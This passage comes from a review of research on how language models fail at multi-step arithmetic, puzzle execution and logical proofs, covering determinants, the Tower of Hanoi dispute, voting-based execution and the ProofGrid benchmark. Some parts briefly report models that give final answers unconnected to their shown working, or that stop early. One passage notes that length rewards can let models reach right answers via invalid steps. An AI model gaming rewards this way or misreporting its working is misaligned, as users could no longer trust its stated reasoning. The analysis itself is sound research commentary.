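Agarwal and colleagues attribute the failures to limited working memory. They think the models know the methods but lose track of intermediate results as the calculation gets deeper. They point out that models described the expansion correctly before failing to carry it out, that models went from making ordinary mistakes to giving up as the matrices grew, and that some types of error appeared only in matrices that were 4 by 4 or larger.

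They didn't test this explanation directly, for instance by examining the models' internal activity, and their error counts provide little support for it. If the models often lost track of results, we would expect many solutions to state a number correctly and then get it wrong when reusing it. Only 12 of the 1,156 failures began with this mistake. The low count doesn't refute the explanation, because a model that gives up early stops before it can make such a mistake. But a model may also give up because its training favoured short answers, or because textbooks often leave such calculations to a computer.

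They also treat the sharp drop on determinants as proof that nested calculations are the bottleneck, because scores fell more gradually on a matrix's *rank*, the number of non-zero rows left after elimination. GPT-4o found the rank of 13 of the 20 five-by-five matrices but none of the 50 determinants. However, a solver can often guess the rank, since it is a whole number from 0 to 5. Many arithmetic slips also leave the rank unchanged, while almost any slip changes a determinant.

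Only 21 of the failures ended without an answer, which makes the limit on response length less of a concern. But three models, DeepSeek-V3.2, Qwen3-235B and GPT-5.2, were allowed 16,384 tokens, twice the usual limit, which may have helped them. Each score on determinants also comes from one run on 50 matrices. Agarwal and colleagues say that margins of error don't apply because they evaluated the complete set of problems. This is true for those 50 matrices, but as an estimate for similar ones, a score of 74% is uncertain by about 12 points in either direction. All ten models are now out of date, and two of them solved every 5 by 5 determinant, so the failures are weak evidence about what the best models of late 2026 can do.

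### Valid steps that lead nowhere

A solution can be unnecessarily long for different reasons, which call for different remedies. A solver who fully expands a 10 by 10 determinant has chosen a poor algorithm. Every multiplication is necessary for that method, so the remedy is a different method. A solver who also computes the trace has added an unnecessary step, because the trace, though correct, doesn't help find the determinant. A solver who finds the determinant by expansion and then again by elimination has added a redundant check. The check lengthens the solution but is often worth the effort, because unrelated mistakes seldom produce the same wrong number.

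*Are Language Models Efficient Reasoners?* (Opedal, Zengaffinen and colleagues, 2025) measures unnecessary steps in school word problems. One problem asks how many parrots Eddie has. Pieter starts with 20 parrots and gives away 6, which leaves 14. Dennie has 19 and Dianna has 4, a difference of 15. Edgar has that many more than Pieter, so he has 29. Edgar has 3 more than Eddie, so Eddie has 26. The problem also mentions that Anatola has 67 keys, 55 fewer than Rahel, and gives similar facts about packets and crayons. A solver can correctly conclude that Rahel has 122 keys, but this doesn't help find the number of parrots.

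The researchers generated 500 problems of this kind from formal rules, in a way that let them prove each problem's shortest derivation. They define the efficiency of a correct derivation as the number of statements in the shortest derivation divided by the number in the model's. The parrot problem needs ten statements, six given and four derived. A solver who also works out the keys, packets and crayons writes nine more, so the efficiency is 10/19, or 53%. The measure counts statements rather than words, so a wordy solution with no unnecessary statements still scores 100%.

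They tested four models and gave each one five worked examples of shortest derivations. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy fell from 65% to 41% when three groups of irrelevant facts were added to each problem. It scored 52% on problems of the same length in which every fact was relevant, so length explains only part of the drop. The reasoning model QwQ-32B fell from 63% to 50% with the irrelevant facts, but scored 65% on the equally long problems without them. DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger reasoning model, fell only from 99.4% to 97.6%.

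Only Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-Math-7B kept to the required format well enough for the main measure of efficiency. When the irrelevant facts shared no names or objects with the question, Llama's correct solutions averaged 60% efficiency. When they shared both, as when a question about Bernhard's telescopes came with facts about his student's telescopes, the average fell to 34%, or roughly three statements for every one needed. Qwen's fell from 44% to 31%. Some of the unneeded statements only repeated irrelevant facts from the problem, but even when Opedal and colleagues counted only derived statements, Llama's averages were 72% and 44%.

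The effect of overlap suggests that the models use shared words to judge which facts are relevant. This heuristic is useful, because facts about keys rarely help with a question about parrots, but it fails when irrelevant facts also mention parrots. A solver can avoid the problem by working backwards from the question. Eddie's total depends on Edgar's, which depends on Pieter's and on the difference between Dennie's and Dianna's, so the solver can ignore the rest of the story.

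Which steps count as necessary also depends on the rules the solver may use. *Certify What You Plant (2026)*, a study of how to build logic problems with a known number of unavoidable steps, found that the average number of such steps fell from 11.1 to 8.7 when single rules could replace several smaller ones. The ranking of problems stayed largely the same. An efficiency of 60% is therefore meaningful only for a particular set of rules, though comparisons between models under the same rules are still informative.

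### Overthinking

Researchers call reasoning *overthinking* when it is far longer than a problem seems to require. Overthinking is easiest to see on trivial questions. A model asked to add 2 and 3 might give the answer, confirm it by counting, subtract 3 from 5 as another check, and then consider whether the question is a trick. These steps may all be correct, and one check may be sensible, but the later ones use time and money and add almost nothing.

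*Schoenfeld's Anatomy of Mathematical Reasoning by Language Models (2025)* lists several attempts to reduce overthinking through further training. One rewards a model for staying close to a length the user sets, another limits tokens during training, and a third teaches the model to spend more computation on harder problems. *ORION (2025)* instead trained models to reason in a compact symbolic notation. Their reasoning was 4 to 16 times shorter than the original model's, and they kept 90 to 98% of its accuracy on mathematics benchmarks.

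Much of the original length was evidently unnecessary. But terse notation can shorten a solution without removing any steps, so we can't tell from these figures how much of the reduction came from fewer steps and how much from fewer words. The small loss of accuracy also suggests that some of the removed text was useful.

Another weakness of rewarding short answers is that a model can learn to reach the right answer in few tokens while still making invalid steps or skipping necessary ones. Opedal, Re and colleagues (2026) point this out in *Learning to Reason Efficiently with A\* Post-Training*, and therefore reward efficiency only when the whole proof is correct.

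### Training on the steps of a search

Their method uses A* (pronounced "A star"), a search algorithm from 1968. Applied to proofs, it works as follows:

1. Put the given facts on a list of candidates.
2. For each candidate, add the number of steps it took to reach it to an estimate of the number still needed to reach the goal.
3. Take the candidate with the lowest total and add it to the established facts.
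4. Derive whatever now follows from the established facts, and put the new conclusions on the list.
5. Repeat until the goal itself is the candidate with the lowest total.

The estimate is a heuristic, but A* is guaranteed to find a shortest proof if the estimate never exceeds the true number of remaining steps and certain other conditions hold. "Shortest" here means the fewest steps in a row, so steps that don't depend on each other count as one. In the parrot problem, a search with a good estimate would skip the keys, because no rule leads from keys to parrots. If the estimate is always zero, A* becomes Dijkstra's algorithm, which explores in all directions without guidance from the goal.

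The researchers wrote out searches of this kind in ordinary language and trained two small Llama models, with 1 and 3 billion weights, to imitate them. They then used reinforcement learning with several rewards, all of which gave nothing for an incorrect proof. One reward treated all correct proofs alike, another favoured proofs with fewer steps, and two others compared the model's search with that of A*. Under these two, a correct proof earned full reward if the search matched A* and half if the search's total score was twice that of A*.

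Without training, the small models had almost no success. After training, the larger one reached up to 93.5% accuracy and up to 97.5% efficiency on ProofWriter, a collection of logic puzzles in simple English. DeepSeek-V3.2, a far larger model that saw only a few examples in its prompt, got 79.6% and 94.3%. The small models had trained on more than 9,000 problems of the same type, so the comparison shows how much specialised training can achieve but doesn't show that they reason better in general.

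The models showed a trade-off between accuracy and efficiency. On ProofWriter, rewarding correctness alone produced correct proofs most often, while the other rewards produced shorter proofs. The trade-off was clearer on a second set of problems, which had longer proofs and many more dead ends. Models trained to imitate A* with a perfect estimate of the remaining steps wrote efficient proofs when they succeeded, but succeeded less often than models trained to imitate Dijkstra's undirected search.

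Opedal and colleagues think that the perfect estimate is hard to learn when there are many possibilities. This makes sense because the examples with a perfect estimate go almost straight to the goal without showing how to find the way. To imitate them, a model has to compute the right direction within its layers before it writes each step. A model that imitates Dijkstra's algorithm can write out the alternatives and check where they lead. Many of those steps are unnecessary in the finished proof, but the model may have needed them to find it.

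## Carrying out a known procedure over many steps

A model can choose a good method and still fail to carry it out. When researchers told models to compute determinants by elimination, for instance, most attempts failed because of arithmetic mistakes partway through. Researchers can study execution separately from the choice of method by putting the whole procedure in the prompt, so that the model only has to follow it.

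### How errors add up

If a model gets each step right with probability p, and a single mistake spoils the result, it completes n steps correctly with probability pⁿ. It completes 100 steps correctly 37% of the time if its accuracy per step is 99%, and 90% of the time if its accuracy is 99.9%. Cutting the error rate to a tenth lets a model complete about ten times as many steps with the same chance of success, so an improvement that hardly shows on short problems can matter a great deal on long ones.

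This law depends on three assumptions:

- As long as everything so far is correct, the chance of getting the next step right is always the same.
- That chance is the same for every problem in the test.
- No mistake gets repaired or turns out to be harmless.

These assumptions are often false. In elimination, later steps involve messier fractions than earlier ones. If a model is perfect on half the problems in a test but gets only 90% of the steps right on the other half, its average accuracy will fall towards 50% as the problems get longer, then level off. Liao (2026), in *Intrinsic Stability Limits of Autoregressive Reasoning*, derives an exponential decline for language models in general, but the proof assumes that each step loses a fixed share of the information separating right from wrong, which is close to assuming the conclusion.

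A clerk who knows column addition but miscopies one digit in a thousand will still get long enough sums wrong. Where the mistakes occur is therefore more informative than the drop in accuracy on longer sums. If the clerk repeats a sum, the slips will turn up in different places, whereas someone who has misunderstood carrying will get the same columns wrong every time.

### Fifteen models and up to 95 steps of arithmetic

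Panda, Kadasi and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs Stop Following Steps*, gave models two numbers, x and y, and a procedure such as this one:

```
S1 = x
S2 = y
S3 = S1 + S2
S4 = S3 − S2
S5 = S4 − S2
S6 = S4 − S2
S7 = S2 + S5
Return S7
```

With x = 8 and y = 7, the five steps give 15, 8, 1, 1 and 8, so the answer is 8. The researchers generated 55,000 examples with between 5 and 95 steps and tested 15 open models, the largest of which has about a trillion weights. Average accuracy fell from 63% at 5 steps to 20% at 95.

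A constant error rate can't produce these two averages. An accuracy of 63% over 5 steps means about 91% per step, which would leave a model almost no chance of finishing 95 steps correctly. The averages combine very different models and operations. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b got 60% of all examples right and Mistral-7B only 1.5%, and accuracy on addition and subtraction was about 35 percentage points higher than on multiplication and division. The overall curve is therefore little help in understanding how errors build up in any one model.

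Average accuracy fell by a further 24 points when steps could use values from up to seven steps earlier, instead of only the most recent ones. This suggests that models had trouble finding the right value in the text as well as calculating with it. The exact size of the effect is uncertain because the labels for depth, meaning how far back a step can reach, are inconsistent. The procedure above is labelled as depth 2, but its last step uses S2, from five steps earlier.

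Many of the failures were not arithmetic errors. Between the shortest and longest procedures, accuracy fell by 43 points and the share of outputs with a readable answer fell by 25, so missing answers could account for up to 25 points of the drop in accuracy. Models also skipped steps more often as procedures got longer. For Qwen3-4B, the share of outputs with the right number of labelled steps fell by 54 points.

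Some models answered before working through the steps. On the example above, Mistral-7B first gave 12 as its answer, then worked correctly through every step to 8, and then gave 12 again, so its final answer didn't come from its working. In other models too, correct working after a wrong first answer rarely led to a correct final answer. When a model's first answer was wrong, it almost never gave the right one later in the same output.

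The prompt partly explains the early answers, because its instructions conflicted. Models had to show every intermediate step, but their output also had to contain only the final answer in its tags. A model that answered immediately followed the second instruction but broke the first, and it had to carry out all the steps within its layers. The multiplication problems are also harder than they look, since some products are as large as 10¹⁹⁰ and the answer had to match a computer's to three decimal places. Panda and colleagues ran each test once and included no commercial frontier models.

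With these limits, the benchmark shows that many open models don't reliably carry a simple procedure through to the end. A model that stops halfway or answers before working through the steps is skipping part of the algorithm, which is different from making random errors while running all of it. The benchmark provides little evidence about how often models make errors when they do write out every step.

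### The Tower of Hanoi dispute

The best-known argument about execution concerns the Tower of Hanoi, a children's puzzle in which a stack of disks sits on one of three pegs, with the largest at the bottom. The player has to move the stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The standard algorithm is recursive. To move n disks, it moves the top n − 1 to the spare peg, moves the largest disk to the target peg, and then moves the n − 1 on top of it. Each extra disk doubles the number of moves and adds one, so n disks take 2ⁿ − 1 moves.

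*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), a study from Apple, tested reasoning models such as o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet on this puzzle and three others. The models did well on small puzzles, but their accuracy fell to nearly zero on larger ones. On the Tower of Hanoi, the collapse began at 7 or 8 disks. Near that point the models also started to write less reasoning, although they were well below their output limit. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models had not developed general problem-solving abilities. In *A Knockout Blow for LLMs?*, published in CACM, the critic Gary Marcus called the results "pretty devastating", but he acknowledged a weakness in the argument.

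A sudden collapse is less telling than it sounds. Because each disk doubles the work, even a constant error rate makes accuracy drop abruptly:

| Disks | Moves | Success at 99% per move | Success at 99.9% per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% |
| 7 | 127 | 28% | 88% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% |
| 12 | 4,095 | practically 0 | 2% |

One result doesn't fit a constant error rate. Claude 3.7 Sonnet made more than 100 correct moves with 10 disks but went wrong before move 50 with 12. The shortest solution for 12 disks begins with the complete solution for 10, so the model needed the same opening moves for both. A solver that followed the algorithm and sometimes slipped would be equally reliable on those moves in either puzzle. Chance could easily put the first slip at move 50 in one attempt and move 100 in another, but averages over the study's 25 attempts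 per size would vary much less. The size of the puzzle probably changed how the model approached it.

The researchers also put the algorithm in the prompt, but the models still collapsed at about the same puzzle size. Critics replied that the models already knew this famous algorithm, so including it made no difference. Shojaee and colleagues then repeated the test on Checkers Jumping, a less familiar puzzle, and got the same result. If the models had failed because they couldn't find a method, they should have done better when given one, so the finding suggests that they had trouble executing it. It doesn't show whether they made random slips or failed to follow the instructions at all.

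### Were the tests fair?

The strongest criticisms came within days. *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a comment written largely by Anthropic's Claude Opus, pointed out that some of the puzzles had no solution. In River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents have to cross a river in a small boat under certain restrictions. This is impossible with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three, yet models scored zero for not doing it. Lawsen was right, and Shojaee and colleagues have dropped those cases. But the models were already failing with three pairs, which need only 11 crossings.

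Lawsen also argued that long solutions run into output limits. At about ten tokens per move, a 64,000-token limit fits the full list of moves for 12 disks but not for 13. The revised study omits puzzles with more than 12 disks. Output limits can't explain a collapse at 8 disks, though, since 255 moves take only about 2,550 tokens. Lawsen conceded that the collapse comes well before the limit and suggested that the models chose to stop early. In one replication, a model wrote that the pattern continued and that it would stop there to keep the answer short.

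This probably explains some failures, but stopping a list early doesn't make the moves already listed wrong, and Shojaee and colleagues found wrong moves, typically around move 40 of the 255 needed for 8 disks. Later tests can avoid the issue by choosing puzzle sizes to suit each model. *BeyondBench* (Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) excludes any problem whose shortest solution wouldn't fit within the model's limit, and uses at most 8 disks for models that can write 32,000 tokens.

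Lawsen asked models for a short program that would solve the puzzle with 15 disks, instead of a list of its 32,767 moves. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, o3 and two other models nearly always wrote a correct one, although Lawsen ran too few trials for reliable figures. The test shows that the models could state the algorithm, perhaps from memory, since the program appears in many textbooks, but not that they could carry it out. Together with the failures on the written lists, it supports the view that the models knew the procedure but couldn't reliably carry it out step by step.

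Shojaee and colleagues also tried to rule out random token choice as the cause. They set DeepSeek-R1 to pick the most probable token every time, and it still collapsed at 8 disks. It did slightly worse than with random sampling, when it solved 18% of the puzzles of that size. This test rules out only errors from random sampling. A network can also make small errors in its internal calculations that depend on the exact input text, and these remain when the software always picks the top token.

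Panda and colleagues mention a later replication in which results varied considerably with the design and difficulty of the task. The original models are now well out of date. More recent experiments address the more useful question of how to make execution reliable.

### A million moves without an error

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, solved the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. They didn't need a powerful reasoning model for this. Instead, their system, MAKER, splits the task into the smallest possible pieces:

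1. Ordinary software gives the model the current position and the previous move, and asks for the next move and the position that results. The model needs the previous move because the strategy in the prompt depends on whether that move used the smallest disk. It sees nothing else of the history.
2. The software throws away suspicious responses, such as those in the wrong format, because a formatting mistake is often a sign that the reasoning is wrong too.
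3. It repeats the question until one answer has k more votes than any other.
4. It passes the winning move and position to the next call.

If the model gives the right answer with probability p and there is only one wrong alternative, then

```
chance that the right answer wins = pᵏ / (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ)
```

This is the gambler's ruin formula, which gives the chance that one of two players wins all the other's money. Suppose p is 99%. With a lead of three votes, the wrong answer wins about once in a million moves, so the system has a 34% chance of finishing the puzzle. With a lead of four, the wrong answer wins about once in 96 million moves, and the chance of finishing rises to 99%. A lead of four still takes only slightly more than four calls per move on average.

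Voting on complete solutions would not work. A model with a 1% error rate per move would practically never produce a correct list of a million moves, so there would be no right answer to vote for.

The whole system produced the perfect run. People decided what counts as a step, and the software keeps track of the position and runs the loop. The model only supplies one move at a time, and the voting compares its answers with each other without checking them against the rules. Still, the perfect run is good evidence that the model's mistakes on this puzzle were scattered slips, as one would expect from a sound procedure carried out with some random error. If the model had strongly favoured a wrong move in even one of the million positions, that move would almost certainly have won the vote.

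### When the model makes the same mistake every time

Voting doesn't help when the mistakes are consistent. Pushkin and Abbé (2026) tested this in *LEAD* using Checkers Jumping. The puzzle starts with n red checkers on the left of a row, n blue ones on the right and one empty cell between them. The two colours have to swap sides, and checkers can only move forward, by sliding into the empty cell or jumping into it over one checker of the other colour. This takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves, or 195 for n = 13. The researchers gave the models an optimal strategy, so the models only had to carry it out.

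With one step per call, o4-mini's error rate on the Tower of Hanoi was at most 8% at any step, for puzzles of up to 12 disks. On Checkers Jumping it made almost no errors at most steps, but on a few steps in the larger puzzles it was wrong more than half the time. Voting over repeated answers can make such steps less reliable. If the right answer has a 40% chance and a single wrong answer has 60%, the right answer wins 23% of votes that require a lead of three and less than 2% of votes that require a lead of ten.

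A single error rate can be misleading, as the results for GPT-5.2 show. With voting, it solved 20% of the puzzles with 13 checkers a side, all of those with 14, none with 15, 96% with 16 and none with 17. Under the simple law, accuracy can only fall as the number of moves grows, but GPT-5.2's accuracy depended on whether a puzzle contained a step that the model nearly always got wrong.

At these steps, the models usually chose the right move but miscopied the row. In rows with a long block of identical letters, o4-mini tended to leave out an R, and GPT-5.2 tended to add a B. The hard steps differed from model to model, so they were not simply the most difficult positions in the puzzle. By the test of the clerk, these are systematic errors, but they don't show that the models misunderstood the strategy. A line of code that counted the cells would catch such mistakes, but Pushkin and Abbé didn't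 allow tools because they wanted to study the models' own abilities.

An alternative, Lookahead-Enhanced Atomic Decomposition (LEAD), gives the model slightly more context. The software first prompts the model for the next step several times and accepts the answer if all the responses agree. If they don't, it prompts the model to write eight steps in a row, starting sometimes from the current position and sometimes from the one before. It discards any sequence that contradicts the moves already made, then takes a vote on the disputed step.

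Starting from an earlier position helps because a step may be hard for a model only when it comes first. In one puzzle, GPT-5.2 got a certain step right half the time when it started at that step, but every time when it started two steps earlier. With 12 checkers a side, LEAD raised o4-mini's success rate from 16% with ordinary voting to 56%. With 13 a side, the rate rose from 0% to 76%.

This reliability took a lot of computation. Solving the puzzle with 13 checkers a side used about 7 million tokens, or about 36,000 per move. The method can still fail when all the first responses give the same wrong answer. GPT-5.2 needed 70 first responses per step to make this unlikely on its largest puzzle.

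The results of both experiments support isolating the steps from each other, but they differ on how much isolation is best. Separate calls prevent errors caused by a long history, but they also remove neighbouring steps that might have helped the model detect a mistake. Pushkin and Abbé cite work by Sinha and others suggesting that models perform worse after their own earlier errors. Pushkin and Abbé also found that GPT-5.2 was much more likely to get the following steps right after a correct first step.

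### A formula for accumulated noise

Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, tried to predict how accuracy falls with length when a model writes the whole solution in one go. They found that a constant error rate per token fits the data poorly, and derived a different formula from four assumptions:

- On a given task, the model behaves like a small transformer whose weights differ slightly from those of one that solves the task perfectly.
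- It writes a wrong token when the error in its internal result exceeds a threshold.
- The largest error in a solution is made up of q independent parts, each following a normal distribution.
- The typical size of this error grows in proportion to the length of the task, c.

The last assumption comes from the way attention works. To add two digits, a model needs to attend to those digits and the carry, but it also gives a little weight to irrelevant tokens, and longer text contains more of them. These tokens come from a small set, such as the ten digits, so the same small errors recur and tend to add up instead of cancelling.

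The accuracy is then the chance that the sum of the squares of the q parts stays below the square of the threshold:

```
accuracy = γ(q/2, q/(2rc²)) / Γ(q/2)
```

Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions, and γ is the incomplete gamma function, which stops the gamma function's integral at a chosen point. The parameter r measures the noise. The typical error reaches the threshold at a length of 1/√r, so a model with a smaller r can handle longer tasks. The parameter q is roughly the number of wrong tokens that are plausible alternatives to the right one.

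For q = 2, the formula simplifies to 1 − exp(−1/(rc²)). The table compares this curve, with r = 0.0001, to the curve for a constant error rate that gives the same accuracy at length 100.

| Length | Accumulated noise | Constant error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 100% | 89% |
| 50 | 98% | 80% |
| 100 | 63% | 63% |
| 200 | 22% | 40% |
| 400 | 6% | 16% |

When noise accumulates, the model is still almost perfect on short tasks, because errors below the threshold disappear each time it writes a token. Accuracy drops quickly once the noise is large enough to reach the threshold. This drop resembles the collapse in the Apple study, but it can happen without the model switching to a worse method or giving up.

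Raju and Netrapalli tested the formula with about 200,000 prompts on Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1. The eight tasks were:

- reversing a list;
- repeatedly multiplying a number by one value and adding another;
- choosing numbers from a list, no two adjacent, to get the largest sum;
- the Tower of Hanoi;
- ordinary addition;
- addition by a prescribed method;
- binary addition;
- multiplication by 7,869.

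For the Tower of Hanoi, they asked for the first c moves with 10 disks. They shuffled the disks' labels so that memorised solutions wouldn't help, and they supplied a rule that needs no planning. The model writes the move number in binary, and the position of the last 1, counting from the right, gives the disk to move. For moves 1 to 7, this gives disks 1, 2, 1, 3, 1, 2 and 1. Accuracy still collapsed, and the formula fitted well. The fitted values of r put the critical length, where accuracy was around 60%, at about 34 moves for DeepSeek R1, 62 for Gemini Flash and 115 for Gemini Pro.

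The good fit is evidence that these models were following the rule with growing noise, which Raju and Netrapalli offer as an alternative to both the "collapse of reasoning" and the explanation in *Faith and Fate*. The evidence isn't conclusive, because they fitted two parameters separately for each model and task, and other curves that start flat and then fall might fit just as well. They acknowledge that the data fit equally well if the error grows with the square root of the length, as it would if the small errors were unrelated, but they prefer proportional growth because it makes the values of q easier to interpret. Yet even with proportional growth, q on the task of repeated multiplying and adding was 13.9 for Gemini Flash and 1.0 for Gemini Pro, although both models had the same possible numbers to choose from.

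A change to the multiplication prompt gives more direct support for the idea that the errors come from attention going to the wrong digits. The researchers told Gemini Flash to turn each number into a polynomial, which labels every digit with its place, such as x³ for the thousands. If the idea is right, labels should help, and the critical length for Flash did rise from about 7 digits to 16, higher than Gemini Pro's without labels. The new prompt also changed the method, for instance by leaving all the carrying to the end, so the labels may not explain all of the improvement.

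### Gemini Pro's addition

The formula failed completely in one case. On ordinary addition, it fit the accuracy of Gemini Flash and DeepSeek R1, but Gemini Pro's accuracy varied erratically with the length of the numbers, even though Gemini Pro was the strongest of the three models on the other tasks.

Raju and Netrapalli suspected that Pro was using different methods for different lengths. The formula assumes a single procedure with a single level of noise, so it can't describe a model that switches between several. To test this, they wrote a prompt that avoided the word "addition" and prescribed these steps:

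1. Split both numbers into digits.
2. Reverse the two lists.
3. Pair up the digits.
4. Add each pair.
5. Work through the sums from left to right, carrying the tens.
6. Reverse the resulting digits.
7. Join them into a number.

The model had to write out the result of each step. With this prompt, Pro's accuracy followed the curve as well.

This is what one would expect if Pro had been switching methods, and noise alone doesn't explain it, because noise was present with both prompts. But the evidence is indirect, because the new prompt also made the model write down every intermediate result, which could have made its accuracy more regular even if it had always used one method. The formula also describes Pro's results better than it explains them, because q is supposed to count plausible wrong tokens and its fitted value was only 0.56, which can't be a literal count. Comparing the steps that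 Pro writes for numbers of different lengths would test more directly whether it switches methods.

Prescribing the method also helped the two models that had followed the curve from the start. The critical length rose from about 16 digits to 24 for Gemini Flash and to 32 for DeepSeek R1. Both models must already have known how to add digit by digit, so the prompt helped by making them write out the algorithm in a form they could follow more reliably.

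## How deductions fail in multi-step symbolic problems

When Raju and Netrapalli prescribed the steps of column addition, each step determined the next. A proof usually allows many valid steps at each point, but only some of them lead towards the goal. Language models can fail by writing a line that doesn't follow from earlier ones, or by not reaching the conclusion.

### A valid proof and an invalid line

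An inference is *valid* if its conclusion is true in every situation where its premises are true. Propositional logic uses letters for whole statements, each of which is either true or false. A *truth assignment* picks true or false for every letter. A *counterexample* is an assignment that makes all the premises true and the conclusion false, and one is enough to prove an inference invalid. Trying every assignment is an algorithm for testing validity, but n letters have 2ⁿ assignments, which is more than a million for 20 letters.

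Take a system with as many equations as unknowns, and let the letters stand for these statements:

- E: two rows of coefficients are equal.
- F: one row of coefficients is all zeros.
- Z: the determinant is zero.
- U: the system has exactly one solution.

*Natural deduction* is a style of proof close to ordinary mathematical writing. Each line is a premise, a temporary assumption, or something that follows from earlier lines by a fixed rule. Here is a natural deduction proof that the system doesn't have exactly one solution:

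```
 1  E or F             premise
 2  if E then Z        premise
 3  if F then Z        premise
 4  if Z then not U    premise
 5     assume E
 6     Z               from 2 and 5
 7     assume F
 8     Z               from 3 and 7
 9  Z                  from 1, 5–6 and 7–8
10  not U              from 4 and 9
```

Line 5 is a temporary assumption, E. Line 6 follows by *modus ponens*, the rule that "if E then Z" and E together give Z. Lines 7 and 8 repeat these steps for F. By premise 1, at least one of E and F is true, and Z follows from each, so Z on line 9 doesn't depend on either assumption. Line 10 follows by modus ponens again.

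Suppose a solver adds the line "E, from 2 and 9" after line 9. This step runs modus ponens backwards, a mistake that logicians call *affirming the consequent*. It resembles modus ponens because it also combines an "if" statement with one of its parts. The step is invalid because when E and U are false and F and Z are true, all four premises are true (an "if" statement counts as true when its first part is false), but E is false. For example, the matrix with rows (1, 2) and (0, 0) has determinant zero but no equal rows.

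Line 10 doesn't depend on the extra line. A grader who looked only at the conclusion would never notice it.

### Five ways to fail

The same example can illustrate the main ways in which a deduction goes wrong:

- *Invalid rule.* The step has a form that doesn't guarantee its conclusion, such as inferring E from "if E then Z" and Z.
- *Missing premise.* The step relies on something that nobody has stated or proved. If premise 3 were absent, line 8 would have no support. A mathematician would probably let it pass, since a matrix with a row of zeros does have determinant zero, but a strict proof has to include it.
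- *Omitted case.* The solver derives Z from E, forgets about F, and declares Z proved.
- *Circular step.* The solver argues that the system doesn't have exactly one solution, so its determinant is zero, so it doesn't have exactly one solution. Both inferences are sound, but the argument starts from what it was supposed to prove.
- *Sound steps that miss the goal.* The solver proves Z correctly and stops there, or proves "not U" and then answers that the solution is unique.

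The categories overlap a little. An omitted case, for instance, is also a misuse of the rule for combining cases.

It also matters whether the error is in the plan or its execution. A rough test is whether a small local correction would make the proof work. If a solver cites line 3 instead of line 2 when deriving line 6, changing that number repairs the proof, so the error is in execution. If the solver plans to prove E first and build on it, but E doesn't follow from the premises, correcting individual lines won't help.

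### Valid steps in the wrong direction

Saparov and He's *Language Models Are Greedy Reasoners* (2022) was among the first papers to separate these two problems in language models. It introduced PrOntoQA, a set of true-or-false questions about categories, many of them with made-up names. In a typical question, every wumpus is a tumpus, every tumpus is blue, and Max is a wumpus, and the model must decide whether Max is blue. Solutions took one, three or five steps. The sentences were simple enough for a program to convert each written step back into logic and check it.

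Versions of GPT-3 got most of the individual steps right. They had more trouble planning which step to take when several were valid. If a problem said that Max belonged to two categories, a model might follow the one that didn't lead to the answer and then fail to return to the other.

Scores on true-or-false questions can hide faulty reasoning, since guessing gets half of them right. Li, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Better Chain-of-Thought*, checked 50 PrOntoQA solutions by Llama-3.1-8B by hand. The model answered 44 correctly, but its reasoning was faulty in 17 of those.

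Aoki and colleagues (2024), in *First Heuristic Then Rational*, gave models multi-step problems with distracting facts, some of which shared words with the question, and examined which fact a model picked at each step. When many steps remained, models relied heavily on surface cues such as shared words. Closer to the answer, they relied on these cues less and more often picked the fact they needed. Aoki and colleagues suggest that the models could look only a few steps ahead, so they fell back on a heuristic when the answer was further away. This fits the finding by Opedal and colleagues, described earlier, that irrelevant facts cause more wasted steps when they share names and objects with the question. The models in these studies are all out of date, and the problems were easy by current standards.

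### ProofGrid

Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026), in *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, tested 24 much stronger models, from GPT-4o to Gemini 3.1 Pro. Their benchmark, ProofGrid, has 15 tasks in which models write proofs, check them, or restore hidden or missing parts. The newest models tested are now several releases old.

Most of the proofs are in NDL, a small language for natural deduction. In NDL the proof above becomes:

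```
case1 := assume E { Z BY mp on premise-2, E };
case2 := assume F { Z BY mp on premise-3, F };
Z BY cases on premise-1, case1, case2;
(~U) BY mp on premise-4, Z
```

Here "mp" is modus ponens and "~" means "not". The whole language fits in a short prompt. Models have hardly ever seen it in training, and the problems are about bare letters, so a model can't recall a textbook proof. An established proof language such as Lean would favour models trained on a lot of Lean.

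A strict checker rejects a proof for a missing bracket just as it does for a fallacy, so Arkoudas and Batzoglou also built a lenient checker that repairs small faults and continues until the first substantive error. It corrects brackets, semicolons and some misuse of the rules, as when a model takes the right half of "A and C" but cites the rule for the left half. The repaired step still follows logically, so the lenient checker never accepts a false theorem. It made about 2.5 repairs per proof for o4-mini.

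The table gives results for three proof-writing tasks.

| Model | Easy, strict | Easy, lenient | Hard families, lenient | Axioms only, lenient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92% | 99% | 72% | 71% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84% | 98% | 53% | 39% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 93% | 99% | 44% | 14% |
| Grok-4 | 59% | 85% | 48% | 16% |
| GPT-5 | 62% | 92% | 37% | 14% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60% | 94% | 33% | 12% |
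| o3 | 53% | 80% | 22% | 12% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (May 2025) | 21% | 60% | 13% | 10% |
| GPT-4o | 10% | 15% | 1% | 2% |

### Good plans, badly written down

Three quarters of the 400 problems in the easy task use at most three letters, so they have no more than eight truth assignments to consider, however long the formulas are. Leniency raised accuracy on this task by 19 percentage points on average. It helped models in between GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.5 most and those two least, because GPT-4o rarely produced a workable proof and Claude Opus 4.5's proofs seldom needed repairs.

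In one proof, Gemini 2.5 Pro described a correct strategy in English, with the right cases and contradictions. It then had to split a statement of the form "p and q and r". The prompt specified that NDL groups such statements to the right, as "p and (q and r)", so the left part is p alone. Gemini treated the left part as "p and q", and the strict checker stopped at that step.

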